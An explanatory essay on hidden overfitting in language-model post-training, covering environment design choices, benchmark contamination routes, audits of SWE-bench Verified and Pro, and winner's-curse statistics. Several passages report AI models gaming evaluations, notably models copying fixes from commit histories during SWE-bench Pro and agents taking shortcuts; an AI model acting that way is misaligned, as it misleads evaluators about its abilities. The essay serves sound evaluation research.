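# Researcher degrees of freedom and hidden overfitting in post-training environment design

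## What choices go into a post-training environment?

Developers of large language models measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They also use the same benchmarks while developing a model, to help them make hundreds of small decisions about how to train it. Psychologists coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for open decisions like these, after finding that seemingly harmless choices about data and analysis could make a false result look convincing. The corresponding problem in language models is hidden overfitting, in which choices made with known evaluations in mind produce a gain on those evaluations that does not carry over to comparable new ones. This can happen even if no test question enters the training data.

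### How post-training works

A language model starts with pretraining, where it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. Post-training is all the training after that. It consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks itself and its parameters are adjusted based on how each attempt scores. Reinforcement learning is now done at large scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of it on about 10,500 processors, during which Beam, a model from the company Reflection, made over 100 million attempts.

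Much of this work is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running software tests. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reduce the procedure to a loop. The developer draws a task x from a dataset, the model π produces an answer y, a reward function r scores the answer, and training shifts the model toward answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point π₀. Training therefore maximises

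U(π) = E[ r(x, y)/c − KL(π ‖ π₀) ],

where E is an average over tasks and answers, KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The developer has to supply the tasks, the reward and the starting model. Clay and colleagues varied all of them in small experiments, and each one changed what the model learned.

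A post-training environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a grader that turns each attempt into a reward. For coding tasks, the software is usually a container, which is a sealed copy of a computer system with the project's files installed, and the grader is a set of tests. The model acts through a harness, which is the set of tools, prompts and control loop that pass its commands to the container and return the results. Developers combine tasks from different sources in fixed proportions, called the data mixture. A trained model's recipe is the full set of choices that produced it, from the base model to the stopping point.

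To avoid fooling themselves about how well a model works, machine learning developers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the model on training data, compare candidate versions on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how the chosen version will do on new cases. Benchmark competitions follow a looser rule, which *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* states as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." A public benchmark is a test set that any developer can run any number of times. A team that runs it every week and adjusts its work based on the scores is using it as validation data, even if the team announces the final score as a test result.

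### One coding environment, decision by decision

Suppose a team wants to improve its model's ability to fix bugs in existing software. In a real project of this kind, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) trained the base model Qwen3.5-9B on tasks from the public dataset SWE-smith, using the harness mini-SWE-agent. After filtering, it had about 6,000 training examples and 400 test examples. Our hypothetical team plans to report its result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. For each report, the model must write a change that makes hidden failing tests pass.

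The team must choose where to get its tasks. It could mine public repositories for bug reports and the pull requests (proposed code changes) that resolved them, as *GLM-5* (2026) did, insert bugs into working code, as SWE-smith did, or buy tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI, and the prices they heard were mostly $200 to $2,000 per task. A team that mines repositories also needs rules for selecting them. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) accepted those with more than 10 stars (users' marks of approval) and at least two merged pull requests, though a cut-off of five or fifty stars would have been just as easy to defend. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) skips repositories that appear in established coding benchmarks to guard against contamination, the presence of actual test questions or answers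 in training data.

The team next chooses a task format. In *CodeMidas* (2026), each task consists of a written statement, a container and a hidden test program that returns pass or fail. SWE-bench Verified uses much the same format. The team could copy this format or write tasks that require a new feature, an explanation of a fault or a review of someone else's code.

Then the team must decide how hard the tasks should be. Common algorithms learn from differences between attempts at the same task, so a task the model always or never solves provides no signal. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts contain no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2% and n = 64, about 27% of batches therefore provide no signal. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees nonetheless set their minimum around there, at a pass rate of 2–3% or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one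 would discard a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes estimating pass rates and removing tasks that were too easy, along with noisy failures. Reflection cut a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million. These filters depend on the model attempting the tasks, so the same rule produces a different training set for a different model.

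Designers of an environment choose its prompt wording, tools and time limits. Reflection sorted the instructions for its command-line tasks into seven styles and 34 substyles to cover the ways users phrase requests. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, cites an extreme case of how tools can affect scores. On one environment of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. Time limits can also change a score by more than most advertised improvements do. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's result by 6 to 15 points. Both examples concern the scoring of finished models, but a team that trains under a limit also has to choose its length. Reflection gave no credit for correctness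 to attempts that exhausted their budget.

The value of partial credit depends on the base model. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce one exact line from a film. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned it after about 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Rewarding near misses could teach even behaviour that the base model almost never showed. Testing partial credit on one base model is therefore a poor guide to its value for another.

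The team must also decide how much weight to give bug fixing relative to mathematics, web search and everything else the model has to learn, and it can change these weights during training. Reflection changed its mixture five times during the Beam run. For about a quarter of the run the model saw only mathematics, science and competitive programming, and for the next eighth only software engineering. Finally, the team chooses the random seed, a number that determines the order of tasks and the other random details of a run.

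| Decision | One option | Another | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | mined pull requests | inserted bugs | vendor |
| Format | bug report, hidden tests | feature request, hidden tests | code review |
| Pass rates kept | 2–70% | 5–50% | 10–90% |
| Prompt wording | original report | rewritten report | short casual request |
| Tools | command line | plus file editor | plus code search |
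| Time limit | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Partial credit | none | share of tests passed | share plus bonus for all |
| Weight in mixture | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Base model | pretrained only | after fine-tuning | newer version |
| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ten decisions with three options each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 recipes. Two later decisions, which saved checkpoint to release and which scores to publish, need no further training. With three options each, they bring the total to 531,441 combinations. Nobody trains that many models, but a team that starts from a default recipe and tries the two alternatives at each step, keeping the best so far, needs only 21 training runs to choose one of the 59,049 recipes.

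Some of these decisions escape notice because they are default settings in a software library. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives an example from Atari games, an older testing ground for reinforcement learning. A training episode can end when the player loses one life or only when the game is over. Two widely used libraries end it after one lost life by default, two others end it when the game is over, and the setting can change an algorithm's performance a great deal. Castro also found that the ranking of two well-known algorithms could change dramatically with the subset of games compared, so the choice of which scores to publish can matter as much as anything in the table.

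Outsiders can rarely reconstruct how developers arrived at a design. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, note that the training data strategies behind the leading command-line agents "remain largely undisclosed". Even when developers publish a pipeline, they tend to present its many choices together. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) argues that agents that search the web and write up answers each involve so many intertwined choices that a reader cannot tell which ones mattered.

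### Degrees of freedom without cheating

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term researcher degrees of freedom for the decisions scientists make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and what to control for. These decisions can raise the rate of false positives, statistically significant findings where no effect exists, above the conventional limit of 5%. They simulated experiments on random numbers, 15,000 for each scenario. When the researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average, the false-positive rate rose to 9.5%. When the researcher could also add ten observations per group if the first test was not significant, adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

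An experiment with real people then produced a false result. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, and wrote down their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for the father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = .040). The data were genuine and the statistical method was legitimate.

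Simmons and colleagues attribute such results to ambiguity about the best decision and the desire for a significant result, and explicitly not to malice. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these thresholds is wrong, so a researcher can choose the one whose effect on the result they prefer. A researcher setting the pass-rate limits in a difficulty filter has the same freedom.

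A team can overfit even if it tries only one recipe. Gelman and Loken (2013) make the equivalent argument for statistics in *The garden of forking paths*. Let y be the data and φ the analyst's choices. A researcher who fixes φ beforehand computes T(y; φ). One who runs many analyses and reports the best computes T(y; φ_best(y)), which is fishing. Gelman and Loken think the common case is T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one, which looked just as reasonable, if the data had been different. They came to regret the terms "fishing" and even "researcher degrees of freedom", because people who know they did not fish conclude that the problem does not apply to them. In *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), Gelman again worries that researchers will assume their work is fine just because they are not cheating.

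Suppose the invented team trains once with a ten-minute limit per attempt and gets a disappointing score on SWE-bench Verified. An engineer reads the transcripts, sees that many attempts ran out of time, and raises the limit to thirty minutes. The change is sensible, but if the score had been good, nobody would have read those transcripts and the limit would have stayed at ten minutes. The training recipe now depends on the benchmark score, even though the team made only one change and did not search over settings.

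The parallel with psychology is imperfect because a developer's choices change the model, while an analyst's choices don't change what is being studied. A longer time limit may make the model a better programmer, and a rising benchmark score is some evidence that it has. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, every significant result was a false positive by construction. When developers make choices based on the score, a gain can reflect real improvement, improvement confined to the benchmark, and luck, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

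### Sutskever's conjecture

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, used almost the same vocabulary about reinforcement learning, in an interview that Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever started from a puzzle. Models did very well on hard evaluations and still made elementary mistakes, such as fixing one bug by creating a second and then fixing the second by bringing back the first. During pretraining, he said, nobody had to think about which data to use, because the answer was all of it. Reinforcement learning forces a choice of environments, and "there are so many degrees of freedom". Developers want good scores on release day, so they ask what training would help with those evaluations. Sutskever thought that this was "something that is done inadvertently". Patel's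 gloss was that the real reward hackers are the human researchers. (Reward hacking ordinarily means that a model collects the reward without doing the task.)

This is a conjecture by a well-informed insider. Sutskever gave no data, relied in part on what he hears about other companies, and said only that the habit "could explain a lot". His other explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, does not involve benchmarks. The conjecture also assumes, as he said, that models generalise poorly from what they practise. If they generalised well, environments modelled on a benchmark would do little harm.

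Decent testimony indicates that developers consider evaluations when making these choices. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, was blunter than Sutskever. He wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, that laboratory teams "inevitably construct environments adjacent to" the regions that benchmarks occupy. According to Lambert, laboratories work to raise their scores on about 50 priority evaluations, publish a subset at the end, and do not disclose which public benchmarks they kept out of the process. He also says they base decisions about data mixtures, settings and the final checkpoint on benchmark scores. These are again insiders' accounts, but they describe routine practice, and the insiders have no obvious reason to invent it.

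The market for environments also links training to benchmarks. Barber and Denain found that laboratories use environments for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, and as a source of worked examples for fine-tuning. Most demand is for training, which an employee of one startup said draws 10 to 20 times as many requests as benchmarking. But the skills overlap, and a researcher at one of the newer laboratories told them that the best builders of training tasks are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". Vendors also use benchmarks as a selling point. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises "Published gains on public benchmarks" and coding tasks that work with SWE-bench "out of the box". Exclusive contracts cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so several laboratories may well train on the same environments, with the same design choices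 built in.

Sometimes the training set and the test differ only in their contents. *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026), from the infrastructure company Prime Intellect, describes a catalogue of about 365,000 tasks available through a single interface. The catalogue includes SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 alongside the training collections, and Terminal-Bench 2 shares its task format and scoring rules with the command-line tasks meant for training. The company also supplies a version of SWE-bench Verified without its 32 slowest tasks, for quick evaluations during training. Sharing code reduces bugs and spurious differences between training and testing, but this setup also makes the benchmark the easiest thing for designers to look at when they make a decision.

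Evidence is harder to find for the other premise, that the resulting gains don't transfer beyond the benchmark. Reflection's own data provide some evidence against it. Before the Beam run included any search or browsing tasks, the model's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, rose from 50.1 to 57.9, so practice in other domains carried over. But Reflection tracked BrowseComp during the run, so the developers could see its scores throughout, even though its questions were not in the training data.

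## How does shaping toward a benchmark differ from training on its answers?

Keeping a benchmark's questions out of the training data, as Reflection did with BrowseComp, prevents only one of the ways a score can rise without a matching rise in general ability. There are at least three others, and most developers regard them as ordinary work.

| Route | What the developer does | How people usually regard it | What would reveal it |
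|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | trains on actual test questions or answers, often by accident | an error, or cheating if deliberate | searching the training data for test items, or getting the model to recite them |
| Training on the test task | trains on material of the same kind and format as the test | legitimate | giving every compared model the same practice before scoring it |
| Selection on test feedback | keeps the recipe or checkpoint that scores best on the test | tolerated, though it breaks the rule of using a test once | scoring the chosen model on fresh items, with a log of earlier test runs |
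| Selective reporting | publishes favourable scores and omits others | common and seldom disclosed | an outsider running the full set of evaluations |

### The four routes in practice

Contamination usually happens because developers collect training data from the same public web where researchers publish benchmarks. The standard defence is to keep the test private. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that this stops only one of five kinds of leak, the presence of the test items themselves in the training data. The data may also include the documents used to write the items, such as the published case reports behind a private medical benchmark. It may include text written after the event that a forecasting question asks about. It may contain so many problems built on one template that a model can answer a new one without the intended reasoning. Finally,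 a model that can search the web or its own container may find the answer during the test.

Angulo and colleagues call all five contamination, which is a broader use of the word than usual. A new question on a familiar template is much closer to what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call training on the test task, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use the term for practices that use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, and they say that it "is not a malpractice". They are concerned about comparisons between models, because one model can beat another just by having had more practice at that kind of task.

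An extreme example comes from robotics, where researchers call the model that controls a robot a policy. The benchmark SimplerEnv tests policies in a simulator, but policies usually train on recordings of real robots, so a high score looks like evidence that a policy can cope with a change of setting. X-VLA, a broadly pretrained policy with 0.9 billion parameters, succeeded in 92 of 96 test episodes. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained four 22-million-parameter policies, one per task, on demonstrations recorded in the simulator with objects placed within a few millimetres of their official test positions. These policies succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes, whereas a similar small policy trained on the real-robot recordings succeeded in none.

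Jiang and colleagues set out to get a high score and adjusted their demonstrations until they did, so the result proves only that this is possible. The example also shows how hard it can be to distinguish practice from contamination. A search for exact copies of the test episodes would probably have found none, but few people would consider training data that differed from the test by a few millimetres fair preparation.

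Selection on test feedback needs no special training data. In the same study, Jiang and colleagues trained a small policy for LIBERO, a robot benchmark with four groups of tasks and no separate validation set. They saved several checkpoints and scored each one on the test. The best checkpoints averaged 97.6%, and the final ones averaged 95.1%. The difference ranged from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points across the four groups. Jiang and colleagues openly describe this as selection on the test set and note that LIBERO's rules allow it. The gain from such selection depends mainly on the number of candidates and the size of the test.

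Some researchers treat such selection as a form of contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take shortcuts in machine learning tasks, lists repeated queries of the same holdout, along with shared and near-duplicate data, as ways information about a test can reach a model. Unlike shared or near-duplicate data, repeated queries leave no trace in the training data, so an investigator would need the developer's records to find them.

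Selective reporting happens after training. Jiang and colleagues write that robotics researchers choose their benchmarks and tune their methods to them, so new papers "almost always claim SOTA [state of the art] on every benchmark they report". The laboratories Lambert described have the same freedom on a larger scale. Developers can also leave out the conditions under which they obtained a score. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, including evaluation papers and material released with models and benchmarks. Only 13% reported how much effort the evaluators had put into getting good answers from the model, and none addressed all five kinds of leak. These figures are rough because the coders often disagreed.

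Outsiders can check for selective reporting by running the evaluations themselves, with every model under the same conditions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, does this for a few benchmarks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in the same simple command-line harness instead of its developer's own.

### Overfitting the items and overfitting their source

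A test set S is a sample of items from some source D, for instance bug reports from a dozen Python projects. People who read the score usually care about a much wider range of work, W. The gap between what they see and what they want to know has two parts:

score(S) − score(W) = [score(S) − score(D)] + [score(D) − score(W)].

The first bracket grows when a model fits the particular items, which Jiang and colleagues call sample overfitting, and the second grows when it fits the narrow source, which they call distribution overfitting. A researcher can use new items from D to estimate score(D), and so the first bracket. The new items can't be used to estimate the second, because they share every peculiarity of the source. A model tuned to short bug reports with hidden tests will do just as well on 500 new reports of the same kind.

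Jiang and colleagues measured both gaps on CALVIN, a simulated table-top benchmark. In its most common version, policies train in three scenes and are tested in a fourth, where they must carry out chains of five instructions. The score is the average number of instructions completed per chain. During training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same positions. To check for sample overfitting, the researchers drew new chains of instructions from the official generator. To check for distribution overfitting, they kept the official chains and drew new block positions from the training range.

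| Policy | Official test | New chains | New block positions | Drop with new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFlamingo (2024) | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 0.50 (21%) |
| GR-1 (2024) | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 | 0.75 (23%) |
| X-VLA (2026) | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 | 1.03 (25%) |

New instruction chains changed the scores by at most 0.11, which is within the noise of repeated runs. A researcher who ran only that check would have concluded that the benchmark was sound. But new block positions lowered every policy's score by at least 0.50 of a task, and X-VLA's rate of completing all five instructions fell from 70.9% to 45.9%. The policies had trained with blocks placed throughout the same range, so the new positions were no further from their training data than the old ones.

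According to Jiang and colleagues, later policies show greater drops, which would be consistent with the field gradually tuning its policies to one arrangement of blocks. The numbers support this only weakly. X-VLA lost twice as many tasks as RoboFlamingo, but it started from a higher score, and the three policies' drops are nearly equal as shares of their official scores. Three policies are also too few to establish a trend. The official positions might also be easier than average, which would produce a drop for any policy, tuned or not. The experiment shows that the official score overstates performance across the range of positions, and that testing with new chains of instructions does not reveal this.

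Their results on SimplerEnv are harder to explain by difficulty alone, because different policies failed on different changes. The test asks a robot to stack a green block on a yellow one. When the researchers reversed the colours in the instruction, the two weaker policies dropped from 20.8% to 9.7% and from 25.3% to 16.0%, while the two stronger ones stayed about the same. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, the stronger policies fell from 59.7% to 31.3% and from 44.8% to 27.4%, while the weaker ones barely changed. Both variations occur in the training data about as often as the official arrangement. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the better policies learned to assume that every block sits on the table, which works on the benchmark but would work poorly in a kitchen.

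On LIBERO, the researchers redrew the starting states and gave each of three policies 10,000 new attempts. Success rates moved by less than one percentage point, so the particular test items were not the problem in these robot benchmarks. The same may not hold for language models, but the experiment shows why a replication that collects new items in the old way can give only partial reassurance.

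### What an overlap audit compares

Developers who want to rule out contamination usually search the training data for test items, a check called an overlap audit. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough one. The researchers generated 1,535 command-line tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on another model's attempts at them. Before training, they compared every task description with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmark tasks.

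Zou and colleagues first checked for exact overlap between training tasks and test items. They counted a pair as overlapping if the two texts shared any run of n consecutive words, using n = 13 and n = 14, and found no overlapping pairs.

Changing one word in every dozen would defeat this check, so they also looked for near-duplicates. One of their measures was the Jaccard similarity of five-word runs,

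J₅(x, y) = |G₅(x) ∩ G₅(y)| / |G₅(x) ∪ G₅(y)|,

which is 1 when two texts contain the same runs and 0 when they share none. The highest value for any pair was 0.006. A second measure compared the words that each text used most distinctively, and a third looked for shared fragments of formulas.

Last, Zou and colleagues compared the tasks by meaning. They had a language model read both full descriptions in each of the 190 closest pairs from these searches and judge whether one task was a copy or light rewording of the other, or the same problem with the names changed. The model found no such pair.

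In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited training tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. They compared 1,049 tasks with the benchmark OSWorld and 825 with ScienceBoard, which covers scientific software. No training instruction was identical to a test instruction, but two tasks in the OSWorld comparison (0.19%) and three in the ScienceBoard comparison (0.36%) had a near-duplicate objective. Unlike Zou and colleagues, they also compared the graders, and found that 22 training tasks (2.10%) used exactly the same grader as an OSWorld task. They attribute this to generic templates, such as a routine that checks a document's formatting.

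A clean audit has limits even as evidence about contamination. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares four ways of measuring overlap and concludes that many prominent model releases underestimated the effect of contamination, probably because their measures missed cases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which reworded test items got past the usual filters and raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. Comparing items by meaning should catch more of these, but both 2026 audits covered only the new training tasks, not the data used to train the base models.

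The audits do not cover the other three routes. Lv and colleagues generated tasks in all ten of OSWorld's application areas, each with a program that checks the final state of the computer, as in OSWorld itself. They recorded which existing environment or task had inspired each new one, and counted this as leakage only if the new task also copied the objective or the grader. That rule is reasonable for a contamination audit, but it permits any amount of training on the test task. Zou and colleagues built their tasks from the same five components as Terminal-Bench's and collected the training attempts with the harness they later used for the Terminal-Bench evaluation.

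The same is true of selection, where a team chooses between designs by their benchmark scores. Lv and colleagues report OSWorld scores for several versions of their method: 62.2% without their handling of old screenshots, 63.7% without their method of choosing tasks, 64.6% without one group of training tasks, and 68.7% for the full method. Such comparisons are good scientific practice, and the paper gives training speed as the reason for at least one of its settings. But if OSWorld scores did guide the design, searching the training data would not reveal it. A search would also miss any benchmark that a team tested its model on but did not report.

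### SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI, which released this version of the benchmark in 2024, wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

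They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. One requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults. Because OpenAI picked problems that were hard for o3, the 59.4% rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 of the 138 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

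Tests that reject correct solutions lower scores, but they also make leaked knowledge more valuable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, had tests for a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A model that passes tests for a requirement missing from the description has probably been exposed to the solution.

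OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference fix for each problem, and 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorized. A separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and the programmer's comment above it, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix from only its identification number.

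These results establish contamination for some problems in models from three developers, but not that anyone trained on the benchmark on purpose. The fixes are in public repositories that many developers use as training data, so the models could have learned them even if nobody had published SWE-bench. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". This goes further than its published evidence, which includes no estimate of how many points any model gained from memorization. OpenAI did not examine the other three routes. Training on the test task is very likely in this case, because vendors sell tasks made to work with SWE-bench, but the audit neither confirms it nor measures its effect.

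### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. Pro's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while Verified has 500, all in Python. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model had recited a complete fix. However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The post criticizes the benchmark for testing a model's ability to "read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

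Frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

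Some of the faults inflate scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too thin to catch an incomplete fix. In the other faulty tasks, roughly 25% of the benchmark, the tests or instructions were unfair to the model. A model that passed every task except these would score about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 35 or so tasks that the engineers thought it should have had trouble passing.

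It may have been good at guessing what the maintainers wanted, or it may have known. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of changes to the code. Those models found the answers during the test, so searching their training data could not have revealed the copying.

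*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that faulty tests and leaked answers need separate checks. A new task can have weak tests, and a task with excellent tests can have a solution that the model saw in training. The paper also cautions against using the gap between scores on an old and a new benchmark to measure memorisation, because the tasks have changed too. Pro's tasks are longer than Verified's and cover more languages, so models would have scored lower on Pro at first even if they had memorised nothing.

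The cause of the 57-point rise is still uncertain. Luck in choosing among recipes cannot produce a gain that large on 731 tasks. Better programming surely explains part of the rise, and practice on similar tasks, decisions guided by the public scores, copied solutions and thin tests may each explain some of the rest. OpenAI's second audit measured only the faults in the tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the tasks. A second score on the sound 70% of Pro would show how far the broken tasks distort the results. An outsider would also need to know how many recipes each developer had tried on the public tasks to find out how far selection distorts the results, but the proposed trail does not include that number.

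## How can choices alone overfit a test that nobody trained on?

Every test score is partly luck, so a team that picks the recipe with the highest score tends to pick a lucky one. The more recipes it compares, the luckier the winner is likely to be.

### Picking the best of many recipes

Suppose that all of a team's recipes are equally good, and each would solve 60% of an endless supply of tasks like those in a benchmark. On any particular 500 tasks, a recipe will score somewhat above or below 60%, depending on which tasks happen to be in the set. The typical size of this deviation, the standard error, is

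SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points,

where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of tasks. A single recipe is about as likely to score too high as too low, but the highest of k scores is almost always too high. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal curve, the winner's score overstates its true pass rate by c(k) × SE on average, where c(k) is the expected highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 recipes c is about 1.87, and for 100 it is about 2.51. The best of 20 therefore looks about 4 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 5.5 points better. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

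The effect is much larger on a small test. With 30 problems and a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 9.1 points, and the best of 20 equally good recipes scores about 17 points above its true pass rate on average.

| Recipes compared | 500 tasks, independent errors | 500 tasks, correlation 0.75 | 30 problems, independent errors | 30 problems, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
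| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 22.9 | 11.4 |

The invented bug-fixing team needed 21 training runs to choose among 59,049 recipes. If none of its ten decisions made a difference, its final score would be the highest of 21 scores and about 4 points too high. Training all 59,049 recipes would increase that error to only about 9 points, because c(k) grows slowly, roughly as √(2 log k).

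In this example, every recipe was equally good, so selection made the reported number wrong but did not make the model worse. When recipes do differ, the winner is usually both better and luckier than the rest. If the true pass rates vary with standard deviation τ and the errors with standard deviation σ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's measured lead over the average recipe is real. That fraction is half when both are 2.2 points, and about a sixth when τ is only about 1 point and σ is still 2.2.

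*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures this effect in systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the candidates that score well. After 19 rounds, the systems' own scores overstated their total gain by an average of 10.8 points when they selected on 16 items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. Scaling down each measured lead removed most of the average error. With 16 items, however, the corrected gain still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, depending on the setting.

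### Correlated errors

Recipes that share a base model and most of their data will fail many of the same tasks, so their errors are not independent. If a benchmark happens to contain many tasks that suit all of them, all their scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't help any one recipe win. If the errors of any two recipes have correlation ρ, only a share 1 − ρ of the variance is individual luck, and the formula becomes

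overstatement ≈ c(k) × SE × √(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.75 halves the overstatement, as the table shows.

This correlation is easy to misjudge. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined five fine-tuned variants of the same small model on two benchmarks, the general knowledge test MMLU (14,042 questions) and the mathematics test GSM8K (1,319 questions). Across all the questions together, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90, which would remove about two thirds of the overstatement. But leaderboards often rank models by the plain average of their benchmark scores. The smaller GSM8K contributed about 91% of the random variation in that average, and the variants agreed much less on it. The correlation between their average scores was only 0.46, which removes about a quarter of the overstatement.

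The answer also depends on whether a new test would change only the questions or the subjects too. When Yang and Chen treated the subjects in MMLU as the random sample, instead of the questions, the correlation between variants rose to 0.92. Outsiders know neither this correlation nor the number of variants for a commercial model. Yang and Chen used 27 variants as an example, the number of Llama 4 versions that Meta reportedly tested on another platform before choosing one to release. In their scenarios, a winner picked from 27 correlated variants needed the same lead over a competitor as one picked from 5 to 19 independent variants.

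In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on SWE-bench Verified directly from the models' results on each task, without assuming a correlation. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, ranked all 173 models on that draw, and compared the winner's score on the draw with the same model's score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times and rescaled the average difference to the size of the full test. To check the method on 14 benchmarks, they picked winners on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

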